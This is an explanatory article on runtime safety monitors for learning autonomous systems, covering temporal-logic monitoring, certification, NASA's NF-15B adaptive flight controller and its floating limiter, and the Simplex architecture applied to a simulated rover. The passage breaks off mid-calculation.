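# Runtime safety monitors for autonomous systems that learn, and how to trust a monitor that changes

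## What a runtime safety monitor checks, and what changes when a system learns

A runtime safety monitor observes a system while it operates and checks whether a stated safety property holds or is about to fail. The system may be an aircraft, a road vehicle or a warehouse robot. The property may be a minimum distance, a speed limit, or a rule that one event must occur within ten seconds of another. Depending on the design, the monitor raises a warning, corrects a single command, or takes control away from whatever was steering. The research field behind these monitors is called runtime verification. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes the field's two main activities as building monitors from specifications and running them on the record of what a system does.

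Engineers use monitors when they cannot fully check a system beforehand. Verification before deployment has to account for every state the system could reach, and large software has too many to check. Learning makes the problem worse. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes systems in which a neural network recognises objects in a camera image or converts sensor data directly into steering commands. Engineers cannot inspect the network's solution step by step, because nobody wrote it that way. A good score on test data is reliable evidence only if most future data resembles the data the developers already had.

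A monitor offers a way round this. The controller, the component that normally drives the system, can be as complicated as necessary, provided that a much simpler part keeps it within bounds and engineers can verify that part. This could help with certification, because a regulator who trusts the simpler part may not need to understand the controller. How far that works depends on what the engineers proved or measured about the monitor, and on whether the result still applies after the controller, the monitor or the surroundings change.

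### One monitor, from reading to intervention

For example, suppose a learned controller drives a cart that carries parts across a factory floor at 2.5 metres per second. The cart's safety property is that it always stays at least 5 m from any obstacle. Once a second, the monitor observes the distance, evaluates the property on the readings so far, gives a verdict, and intervenes if the verdict calls for it. In the invented readings below, the cart drives towards a parked forklift, which moves away some seconds later. The table skips the seconds in between.

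| Time (s) | Distance (m) | At least 5 m now? | Margin now (m) | Lowest margin so far (m) | "Always at least 5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | yes | +7.0 | +7.0 | undecided |
| 1 | 9.5 | yes | +4.5 | +4.5 | undecided |
| 2 | 7.0 | yes | +2.0 | +2.0 | undecided |
| 3 | 4.5 | no | −0.5 | −0.5 | false |
| 8 | 6.0 | yes | +1.0 | −0.5 | false |

Observation is the step that is easiest to take for granted. The property covers "any obstacle", but the monitor can only check the obstacles that the sensors and perception software report. If the software misses a pedestrian, every later calculation can be correct for the reported obstacles and still leave the pedestrian out. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) count this gap between the reported and actual surroundings among the field's main unsolved problems.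 They also note that some properties are unsuited to monitoring because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future, or because they take longer to compute than the machine can wait.

To evaluate the property, the monitor needs an exact version of it. Temporal logic supplies one: it adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary statements about a system's state. Signal temporal logic is the variant for quantities that vary over time, such as distance or speed, and it gives a number as well as a yes or no. In the definition that Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, use, the margin of a simple condition is the amount by which the condition holds. For the cart at time t that is d(t) − 5, where d(t) is the distance in metres. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the period:

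ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5)

"Eventually" takes the highest margin, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" flips the sign. A positive ρ means the property held, and its size is the margin; a negative ρ means the property failed. Conventions differ when ρ is exactly zero. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfied, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive. The difference matters little on a factory floor, where no sensor reads to the millimetre, but it matters to anyone comparing the verdicts of two monitors.

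In practice, the properties a monitor checks often combine several conditions with a deadline. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a monitor for air taxis and drones that checks the positions other aircraft broadcast. Since a broadcast can be wrong or forged, the monitor compares it with data from the aircraft's own active surveillance sensor. Among other conditions, the two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in altitude, and the check must succeed again every ten seconds. An automatic system may manoeuvre only in response to traffic that has passed this check. The team writes these requirements in a formal language, RTLola, and a compiler generates the monitor from them, which makes it easier to trace each line of the running code back to a requirement.

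### What a finite record can decide

The last column of the table stays at "undecided" for as long as all is well, because a monitor can observe only the beginning of a run that may go on indefinitely. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) describe the verdicts that such a beginning allows. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every possible continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. They treat "?" as the absence of a truth value, a placeholder until more observations arrive.

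"Always at least 5 m" can therefore become false, and it then stays false, because the forklift's departure doesn't change the reading at three seconds. It can never become true while the run is open-ended, because the next reading might be 4 m. "Eventually the cart reaches the loading bay" becomes permanently true when the cart arrives, but waiting can't prove it false, because the cart might still arrive later.

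Suppose the property covers only the first ten seconds, and the sensor can return anything from 0 to 50 m. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every margin still possible. After the reading at two seconds, the interval runs from −5 to +2.0. A future distance of 0 m would bring the margin down to −5, and no future reading can raise it above +2.0, because "always" keeps the lowest value. The verdict therefore stays open. After the reading at three seconds, the interval runs from −5 to −0.5. Every possible margin is now negative, so the verdict is false seven seconds before the period ends. If every reading up to the tenth second had stayed above 5 m, the interval would have shrunk to a single positive number and the verdict would have been true. The same researchers also used early verdicts to stop simulations as soon as the answer was certain, which cut simulation time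 by 10 to 20 per cent in most of their experiments.

A thousand hours without a violation do not prove that a system will never violate a safety property. They may be good evidence about the next hour, but only when combined with a statistical argument (the next hour resembles the previous thousand) or a physical one (the cart cannot get closer than this). Both kinds of argument rest on assumptions that may no longer hold after the system changes.

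Deshmukh and colleagues assume that a signal keeps its last value until the next reading. The cart, moving steadily, crosses the 5 m line at 2.8 seconds, but the monitor registers the crossing only at 3 seconds. A dip that began and ended between two readings would not show in the margin.

### A correct verdict can come too late

The monitor correctly reports the violation at three seconds, but by then it is too late to prevent it. Braking would have been too late even at two seconds, when the cart still had 2 m to spare. Suppose the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the cart by 2.5 metres per second every second. The cart travels 1.25 m before the brakes respond and another 1.25 m before it stops, 2.5 m in all. If braking starts at 7.0 m, the cart stops at 4.5 m, which is closer than the limit allows. If it starts at 9.5 m, the cart stops at 7.0 m. Braking therefore had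 to start at the one-second reading, when the margin was +4.5 and nothing looked wrong.

To prevent violations rather than only detect them, a monitor has to check whether the system is still in a recoverable state, one from which a known safe response is guaranteed to keep it safe. With one reading a second, the cart can travel 2.5 m between readings, so the monitor has to trigger the brakes at any reading below 10 m (7.5 m to stop in time, plus 2.5 m until the next reading). This threshold assumes that obstacles stand still and that the cart never exceeds 2.5 m/s. Engineers who derive a switching rule for a real vehicle have to account for the motion of both the vehicle and the obstacles.

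Researchers classify monitors by how they respond to a verdict. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes passive monitors, which flag a violation without changing the system, from monitors that adapt the system after a violation, and from enforcers, which anticipate a violation and block or replace the offending action. He says an enforcer should be sound, so that the property always holds under its control, and transparent, so that it doesn't interfere with a system that is behaving correctly.

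Replacing a vehicle's unsafe action usually requires another controller that is ready to drive. Zheng and colleagues describe two forms of replacement. A shield rejects or alters single commands while the learned controller keeps control. A switch hands the vehicle to a simpler, verified backup controller, which might only brake, hover or land. The combination of an unverified controller, a verified backup and a verified switch between them is called Simplex. In his slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, compares it to a guardrail. The untrusted controller operates freely inside the envelope, and the certified controller takes over when the system reaches the edge.

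Coverage and the number of false alarms measure how well such a monitor works in practice. Coverage is the share of hazardous situations allowed by the controller from which the monitor rescues the system. If the cart's controller would have broken the 5 m limit 40 times in a year and the monitor prevented 38 of these violations, coverage is 95 per cent. A false alarm is an intervention or warning when the controller would have stayed safe, for instance because it was about to turn at 8 m anyway. These measures correspond to Cassar's two demands, since imperfect soundness lowers coverage and imperfect transparency produces false alarms. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. Moving the cart's threshold from 10 m to 15 m would prevent more violations but would also stop the cart in front of every shelf.

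A false alarm and a missed hazard are seldom equally serious. Ellis and colleagues compare a car that stops for nothing with one that hits a pedestrian. False alarms still matter, however. Torens and colleagues report that aviation guidance on monitor design calls for robustness against "nuisance trips" and an explicit allowance for the time it takes to confirm a fault and react. The rates of both errors depend on the controller as well as the monitor. Coverage, for example, is measured on the hazards that one particular controller gets into, so retraining the controller can change it even if the monitor stays the same.

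### Why certification expects a finished design

Aviation has the most developed rules for approving safety-critical software, and they assume a finished product. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) explain in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, that developers must completely specify the correct behaviour of a system, and verify it, before operation begins. Rushby (2008) writes in *Runtime Certification* that the traditional assessor expects the software, the system around it and all the supporting evidence in their final form.

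For the most demanding class of air taxi, European rules expect failures that cause fatal accidents to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, according to Torens and colleagues. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no flight test programme can demonstrate that rate. Confidence has to come largely from how the developers specified, built and checked one known design. The standards require more rigour for failures with worse consequences, from level D (minor) to level A (catastrophic). Adding a monitor can mean that the complex function it watches no longer has to meet the highest level, but the monitor itself must then meet the highest level that the function requires. This moves the strictest requirements to a smaller component, which helps as long as that component stays small and does not change.

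Software that changes after approval breaks the chain, because a test result for version 4 applies only to version 4. In another set of slides, *Certifying for the Unexpected*, Rushby places adaptive systems at the far end of a continuum. The final design is already delayed when an operator configures software while loading it, or when the software reconfigures itself after a fault, and learning in operation delays it indefinitely. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) looked back on five decades of research into adaptive control and found that no flight controllers with learning algorithms had been deployed commercially, which he attributed to the certification process.

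Learned software is hard to fit under existing safety rules even when it does not change. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* observes that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. The designer of a neural network can explain how the training worked, but that does not explain every aspect of the resulting design.

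One response is to make the reasoning explicit in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, proposed assurance cases for adaptive systems because prescriptive standards draw on experience with earlier products, and fast-moving fields have too little of it. The main claim in the cart's case would be that the cart keeps 5 m from obstacles. Narrower claims would support it: the sensor detects every obstacle within 15 m, the brakes respond in half a second, the cart never exceeds 2.5 metres per second, and the switch meets its specification. Each of these has its own evidence, such as test logs or a proof.

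This layout helps when something changes. New tyres, for example, affect the claim about the brakes but not the proof about the switch. Zheng and colleagues want assurance cases to stay open during operation, so that incoming data can strengthen or refute a claim. They present this as a research agenda and acknowledge that no one has yet developed principled rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after an update.

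### Four situations, and a world that moves under all of them

In offline learning, training ends before the system goes into operation, and its parameters are then frozen. In online learning, the parameters of a controller or monitor change while the system operates. The FAA avoids the word "online" because it could be confused with the internet. It speaks instead of "learned" and "learning" AI, and treats them as separate problems. It can assess learned AI during design and validation and then accept it, according to Urban Air Mobility News's report on the FAA's AI safety roadmap. Learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", according to a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

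That distinction is too coarse for monitored systems, because both the controller and the monitor can learn. Research has not always distinguished between them. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) remarks that much of the work on runtime safety for robots concerns either the controller alone or fixed rules for a fixed program. It helps to ask whether each component changes and where the monitor's rule came from.

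The simplest arrangement is a frozen controller with a fixed monitor. The controller has finished training, engineers wrote the monitor's rule by hand, and neither changes after testing. Coverage and false alarms measured in testing therefore remain informative as long as the operating environment stays the same. Conventional certification comes closest to fitting this arrangement, although the controller's network is still hard to explain.

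When the controller changes but the monitor stays fixed, some of the evidence for the monitor still holds and some may not. The effect on the monitor is much the same whether the controller learns online or its developers retrain it offline and release a new frozen version each month. A proof that the brakes can always stop the cart from 7.5 m does not depend on which controller is driving, so it still holds after retraining if the new controller keeps to the speed limit the proof assumed. The measured coverage of 95 per cent may no longer hold, because it was based on the old controller's mistakes and the new one may make different ones.

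A monitor can also be learned, trained offline and then frozen. Designers resort to this when nobody can write the rule by hand, for instance when the monitor must judge whether a camera image is of a kind the controller can handle. The monitor doesn't change in service, so assessors at least have a fixed component to evaluate. But the evidence about it is mostly statistical and depends on the data the developers chose for training and testing. The monitor therefore has the same weakness as the learned controller, unlike the simple, verifiable guard originally proposed.

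The last case is a monitor that changes in operation, by shifting a threshold or rewriting its rule using new data. If the cart's monitor lowers its threshold from 10 m to 8 m because most of its interventions were unnecessary, it will produce fewer false alarms, but it will sometimes brake too late. Approval of the original threshold is no evidence for the new one. The change needs separate justification, perhaps a proof that every permitted update preserves the property, or an independent check on each update before it takes effect.

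The operating environment can change under any of these arrangements, even the one in which the code stays fixed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or calibrated on and the data it meets in operation. Suppose the cart's braking was measured on a dry floor, but the floor is now wet and the cart slows by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The monitor does not intervene at a reading of 10.1 m, but it brakes one second later, when the reading is 7.6 m. On the dry floor the cart would have stopped 5.1 m from the obstacle; on the wet one it stops at about 4.3 m. The controller and monitor have not changed, and the proof about the switch is still mathematically valid, but it assumes a dry floor. Zheng and colleagues make the more cautious point that a shift need not make operation unsafe at once but can invalidate the calibration behind a threshold.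 A monitor that reads only distances would not detect the shift until the cart had already come too close.

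## The F-15 that learned in flight

In 2006 two NASA test pilots flew an NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 at the Dryden Flight Research Center in California, for NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project. The aircraft's controller kept learning during flight, while its monitor followed rules that engineers had set before take-off.

The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Crews have landed badly damaged aircraft, but usually through great skill and luck. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues argue in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that an adaptive controller could reduce the need for both. Since nobody can list every way an aircraft might break, the designers wanted a controller that could adjust without any information about what had failed.

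Engineers could simulate damage to the NF-15B in two ways. They could program its canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing, to make the aircraft less stable, or they could freeze one of its stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. The ordinary control laws ran on four redundant channels, while the learning software ran on a single research computer. This kept the installation simple, but it left no second computer to expose a fault in the first.

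The project's first generation used a network that learned in flight to estimate the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients. During the flights of summer 2003, the team recorded these estimates but did not pass them to the controller, so a wrong estimate could have spoiled the data but could not have moved a control surface. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that engineers had trained an earlier, fixed network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. The team left the mistake in place to see whether the online estimates would correct it. The estimates changed one pitch coefficient by more than 50 per cent, and a simulation using the new values matched the flight data better.

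In the second generation, the network's output went to the controls. The 2006 flights tested this version, and a revised one, Gen 2a, followed.

### A correction on top of a conventional control law

When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. A simplified model of the aerodynamics then works backwards from the desired motion to the surface positions that should produce it. Because that model is imperfect, a conventional feedback law compares the actual motion with the desired motion and corrects the difference. The neural network adds a further correction:

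U_ad = Wᵀ B_a

Here B_a is a list of inputs, such as the angle of attack and the commands in the other axes, and W is a list of weights, one for each input. Roll, pitch and yaw each have their own network. It is a very small one by present standards: the pitch network has seven weights. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the rule that changes the weights, 80 times a second:

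Ẇ = −G (U_err B_a + L |U_err| W)

Ẇ is the rate at which the weights change, and U_err is an error signal that grows as the aircraft departs from the reference model. The first term inside the brackets changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The adaptation gain, G, sets how fast the weights change. The second term, a damping term, pulls every weight back towards zero with a strength set by L. If the error keeps the same sign and an input stays constant, that input's weight stops growing when the two terms balance, at the point where the size of W equals the size of B_a divided by L. Doubling L therefore halves the largest value the weight can approach.

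The error multiplies both terms, so the weights change only when the error is not zero. To keep the network from reacting to every small error, the engineers added dead zones, thresholds below which the learning rule treats an error as zero. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with no simulated failure, and set each threshold at 120 per cent of the errors they saw. They also put fixed limits on the weights, which restricted how much the network could contribute.

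In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that this design keeps the tracking error and the weights bounded. Such a proof uses a quantity, comparable to energy, that decreases whenever the errors or weights become too large, so they cannot grow indefinitely.

A bounded weight can keep changing forever without settling, and a bounded error can still be large enough to break the airframe. The proof also covers only the equations, and a faulty research computer could send a command that the learning rule would never have produced. The project needed a monitor for these cases.

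### The alarm at 6 g

The engineers worried most about a hardover, a command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. A hardover can overload the structure and throw the crew about. The pilots required that disengaging the network never disturb the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight.

The first monitor compared the aircraft's motion with fixed limits on angle of attack, rotation rates, acceleration, speed, altitude and other quantities. If any value crossed its limit, the monitor disengaged the network and returned control to the conventional laws. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe what happened when they simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on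 to a peak of about 10.5 g. (Their table of limits allows no more than 5 g, and they do not explain why the trip came at 6.)

The monitor had worked as specified. A bad command increases acceleration only after the control surface has moved and the aircraft has rotated. By the time the monitor detected the excess, the nose was already swinging upwards, and removing the command did not stop it. The factory cart that braked at 7 m had the same problem.

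Lowering the limit would not have solved the problem. The flight tests included turns at 3 g and 4 g, so a limit low enough to leave room for the overshoot would also have disengaged the network during the manoeuvres that NASA wanted to study.

During a hardover in roll, the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor never triggered. Larson and colleagues judged that response unacceptable too. The weakness was different from the one in pitch, where the monitor had checked the right quantity but reacted too late. None of the quantities it checked showed the hazard in roll.

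### The floating limiter

The replacement monitor checked the network's commands before they reached the control laws. This was difficult because a large command is not necessarily a fault. After a stabilator jams, the network may need a large, steady correction just to keep the aircraft level, and it may also need to make small corrections very quickly. The engineers wanted to allow both kinds of correction and still stop a large command that arrived suddenly and persisted.

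Their solution was a window that moves with the command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as it likes. The window tries to centre itself on the command but can drift only slowly, so a command that moves quickly in one direction soon reaches the edge. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the upper edge at step n as

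UB(n) = min [ s(n) + D, UB(n−1) + R h ]

where s is the command, D is the distance from the command to the edge when the window is centred, R is the fastest permitted drift and h is the time between steps. The lower edge works in the same way in the other direction.

With Larson and colleagues' settings for pitch, the limiter lets through little of a hardover. The network's command is an angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared. Before any simulated failure, D is 52 and the window drifts by at most 1 unit per second. Suppose the command is near zero when a fault sends it to 250. The upper edge of the window is at 52, so the limiter passes on only 52. It also stops the network from learning and starts a timer. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds, the limiter disengages the network. By then the edge has moved only to 52.1. If the command returns inside the window before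 then, the timer resets and the flight continues.

Because the window moves with the command, a command that grew slowly enough could never reach the window's edge. The engineers therefore added a fixed outer limit, 300 in pitch, and the network disengages immediately if the command exceeds it.

In the simulations that had defeated the first monitor, the floating limiter held the excursion to about 2.3 g. The team then simulated the same kind of fault, a hardover, at half-second intervals through the planned manoeuvres, one per run, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. In one simulated canard failure, the aircraft peaked at 11 g without the limiter, and the predicted load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g, or 1.5 g above level flight, and the load stayed well under 80 per cent of the design limit.

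The floating limiter restricts the command whatever the network's weights are, so its basic restriction does not need a new proof each time the network learns. The loads that a permitted command produces still depend on the aircraft, its condition and the manoeuvre, and the simulations cover only the combinations that the team ran. They also concern only one kind of fault. By design, the limiter can pass a command that oscillates inside the window, even if the oscillation makes the aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

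The limiter also raised false alarms. With the largest simulated failures, it sometimes disengaged the network within a few time steps of engagement. The simulation's scripted stick movements partly caused this, and the team avoided the problem by replaying recorded inputs from human pilots, who compensated for the reduced stability.

Napolitano and colleagues, a West Virginia University team that helped design the monitor, had faced the same trade-off earlier. They considered 36 signals from the tracking errors and the networks, and found in simulation that any of them could be the first to reveal a problem. In one simulated failure, the network's output revealed the problem but the sum of its weights did not, and in another the reverse happened. They still cut the list to six signals and dropped the sum of the weights, because a simpler monitor was easier to validate. They wrote that tuning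 could recover some of the lost detection speed but would produce more false alarms.

A more serious limitation is that the monitor's settings depended on what had broken, information the learning controller did not need. The window had to be tight before a failure, looser for the first three seconds after it, and different again once the aircraft had settled. Engineers chose the drift rates separately for each type and size of simulated failure. In pitch, for example, the window could drift at 60 units per second after a 2-degree stabilator failure but at only 1 or 20 after a canard failure. During a test, the failure was known because the crew had picked it from a cockpit menu. Real damage would not be selected in advance, and the simulations do not establish how well the limiter would work with the wrong settings.

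### What adaptation improved

The clearest benefit came when NASA used the canards to make the aircraft less stable in pitch. A multiplier of 1 left the canards' normal response unchanged, and more negative values made the simulated failure worse. Bosworth measured two stability margins. His gain margin is how much the feedback could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how much more lag the feedback could tolerate, in degrees of an oscillation. For both, a number further from zero is better.

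| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without adaptation (dB) | Gain margin with adaptation (dB) | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −5.3 | −6.3 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | −3.1 | −6.5 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 | −4.6 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | −1.7 | −5.0 | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | −0.6 | not flown | 12.4° | not flown |

At −1.50, the aircraft could lose about 18 per cent of its feedback strength before becoming unstable without adaptation, and about 44 per cent with it. The network also brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model, but not close enough to meet the project's target of a difference that pilots would not notice.

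The results with a frozen stabilator were much less encouraging. With one stabilator stuck, a pitch command produces only half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that adaptation generally improved the pitch response and, in one case, cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But it also created a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, where the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and reinforce each other. On a handling scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, one pilot rated precise formation flying at 4 without adaptation, but gave the sideways control a 7 with it.

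The researchers traced this to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch commands. Another weight, in the roll network, could have offset the effect. When they increased that weight in a model of the aircraft, the roll response returned to normal. In flight, the weight hardly changed, because the roll errors during the oscillation were smaller than the dead zone, the threshold that stopped the network from learning needlessly. The dead zone therefore kept the network from correcting a problem it had helped to create. Burken and colleagues concluded that a dead zone sized for a healthy aircraft may not suit a damaged one.

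There were only two pilots, and they were learning too. One pilot's handling rating for the same stabilator failure improved from 6 on his first attempt to 3 on a later flight because he had got used to it. The network was off both times. Some of the difference between any two flights may come from practice, so it is hard to say how much the network helped or hurt.

### Weights that would not settle

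Bosworth had hoped that the weights would stop changing once the aircraft was following the reference model well. With the larger canard failures, however, continued manoeuvring kept changing them. This happened even during the stability test, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed to measure the margins. No aircraft could keep up with the fastest movements, so errors appeared and the network adapted to them, which changed the system while it was being measured.

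When the pilot repeated this test without resetting the weights, one of them reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely than before because the network had strengthened the feedback. Stronger feedback improves the gain margin for slow motions, shown in the table above, but reduces the margin for fast ones. Bosworth warned that strengthening it further could eventually set off vibrations in the aircraft's structure. Normal flying does not include such a test, but he thought gusts or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

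The learning rule contains nothing to prevent this, because it reduces the tracking error but does not measure stability. Burken and colleagues identified a way for the process to reinforce itself. Signals took four or five time steps, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to travel between the network and the flight computer, and this delay produced errors that no weight could remove. One of the network's inputs also contained the output of the conventional feedback law, which was computed from the same error. The corresponding weight therefore tended to grow in one direction until the feedback was strong enough to cause oscillations, which increased the error and made the weight grow faster. Gen 2a removed that input, and Burken and colleagues report significantly better results with jammed surfaces. The original design had this problem even though the Lyapunov proof covered it too.

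Continued adaptation also makes the margins hard to interpret. Gain and phase margins are defined for a system that responds to the same input the same way every time. Engineers measure how much the feedback loop amplifies and delays oscillations at different frequencies, then calculate how close the loop is to instability. If the weights change during the measurement, the slow and fast oscillations test different controllers. Bosworth dealt with this by fixing the weights at their average values over the test, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. He then repeated the calculation with weights from different moments. The results fell on either side of the response measured in flight, so the approximation was reasonable for that flight.

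The margins may no longer apply after the next manoeuvre, when the weights are different. Engineers could calculate the margins for every combination of weights within the limits, which would be laborious but useful. Even then, stability would not be guaranteed, because a system can be stable at each fixed setting and still become unstable while it moves between them.

### Why NASA could fly it

NASA restricted the flights until the remaining risk was acceptable for a research aircraft with test pilots, and did not claim to have shown that the learning controller was safe in general. The cleared envelope ran from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and stayed below the speed of sound. The 2006 flights tested the network's response to failures at only one altitude and speed within that envelope. The pilots began with the mildest failures and worked up. The control room had to approve each switch selection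 before the crew made it, and afterwards checked that they had made the right one. The pilots had three ways to disengage the system. During formation flying they kept further from the other aircraft than usual, in case the system disengaged unexpectedly.

For the 2006 flights, the team chose only manoeuvres for which it predicted loads below 70 per cent of the design limit. Measured loads mostly stayed below that figure, but a few on the ailerons reached 84 per cent. The engineers had first tried to run their structural loads model on board as another safety monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues later thought that it would not have been accurate enough either. They kept having to adjust its limits after flights, and if the model had been on board, each adjustment would have required new software and another round of tests.

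The research software was also approved with known defects. Larson and colleagues found discrepancies that would have required a new version to fix, judged them minor, left them in and wrote procedures to avoid them. That is sensible in a programme where a trained crew and a control room follow the procedures on every flight, but an airline could not rely on this. Apart from the current rules on online learning, routine certification also calls for evidence covering all the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

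The last protection was a switch back to the conventional control laws, much as in the Simplex arrangement. It worked partly because the damage was simulated. In the scheme Napolitano and colleagues designed, switching back also cancelled the simulated failure, so the pilot got back an undamaged aircraft. After real damage, the stabilator would still be stuck when the network disengaged, and the conventional laws would have to fly the kind of aircraft for which NASA had thought a learning controller might be necessary. The flight tests gave no evidence that the conventional laws could do this for damage that nobody had simulated.

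## A rover retrained behind a verified switch

Nobody had verified the NF-15B's backup control laws for real damage. In the Simplex arrangement, engineers verify the backup controller first, then build a switch that never lets the system leave the states from which the backup can keep it safe. If both steps succeed, they can change the main controller as often as they like. Phan, Grosu and colleagues tried this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) on a simulated rover whose main controller retrains while the backup drives.

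### An arrangement made for upgrades

Simplex was designed from the start for software that changes. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories that needed new control software but had to keep running. In one of their examples, a research department improves a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager does not want to install it. The technician who wrote the control programs has left, and the last attempt to modify them shut the process down.

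Duplicate computers did not help. If three computers vote on each command and engineers upgrade only one, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If engineers upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the faulty command wins the vote. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

Sha and colleagues instead checked what the commands did to the plant, rather than comparing the commands with each other. Two controllers can then issue quite different commands, as long as both keep the plant within the same safety limits. A new controller first runs alongside the old one with its output ignored, and takes over once that output has settled. The team demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. They write that such changes could improve the balancing but never degrade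 it, although they give no measurements. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the arrangement to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the idea its best-known form. Crenshaw (2008) describes the idea as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

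The early versions could switch only from the main controller to the backup. Once the main controller had issued a dangerous command, it stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it by hand. Technicians can do that in a factory, but a robot on a mission would have to finish the job with a backup controller that may do little more than brake. Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for returning control to the main controller, and a way to correct it first.

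### Recoverable states and the two switching conditions

Let s be the current state, a the command that the controller proposes, and f(s, a) the state one time step later. The backup controller's own command in state s is β(s). The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

f(s, β(s)) ∈ R for every s in R

When the system is in R, every command from the backup controller keeps it there, so the system can stay safe for as long as the backup controller drives.

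The forward switching condition determines when the backup controller takes over. It must hold whenever f(s, a) lies outside R, that is, whenever the proposed command would lead to a state from which the backup controller can no longer guarantee safety. It may also hold in other cases, which reduces performance but does not compromise safety.

To prove that the system stays safe, suppose it starts in R. If the proposed command keeps it in R, the switch can let the command through. If not, the switch discards the command and uses the backup controller's, which keeps the system in R by definition. Either way, the next state is in R, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Since R contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

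The proof does not depend on how the controller chose its command, so retraining cannot invalidate it. Even a controller that issued random numbers would be covered. As long as the assumptions hold, coverage is complete for every possible controller, unlike the factory cart's measured 95 per cent.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, prove a version for systems whose state changes continuously. Their forward condition also rules out unsafe states during the time step, because a system can be safe at both ends of a step and unsafe in the middle. They derive the condition automatically from a barrier certificate, a function of the state that shows whether the system is still safe. They applied the architecture to a neural network that controls voltage in a simulated local power grid, and report that the grid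 stayed safe even when they attacked the controller to make it misbehave. This is a harder test of the "any controller" claim than retraining, which is meant to improve the controller.

The reverse switching condition decides when the controller gets control back. It may hold only in states where the forward condition does not, and in practice it should be stricter, or the two controllers would keep passing control back and forth at the edge of the region. Phan and colleagues use two versions. One requires the state to be far enough from the edge, and the other requires a short simulation to show that the controller would not trigger the forward condition again within, say, ten steps. A poorly chosen condition makes the system less efficient but not unsafe, because the switch still checks every command.

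### The rover's thresholds

The simulated rover is a disc 20 cm across that must reach a target in a field with 12 round obstacles. It has 32 distance sensors around its edge, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum braking rate of 1.6 m/s². The switch makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its safety property is that the rover can always stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle.

At speed v, the braking distance is v² / (2 × 1.6). At top speed this gives

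0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m

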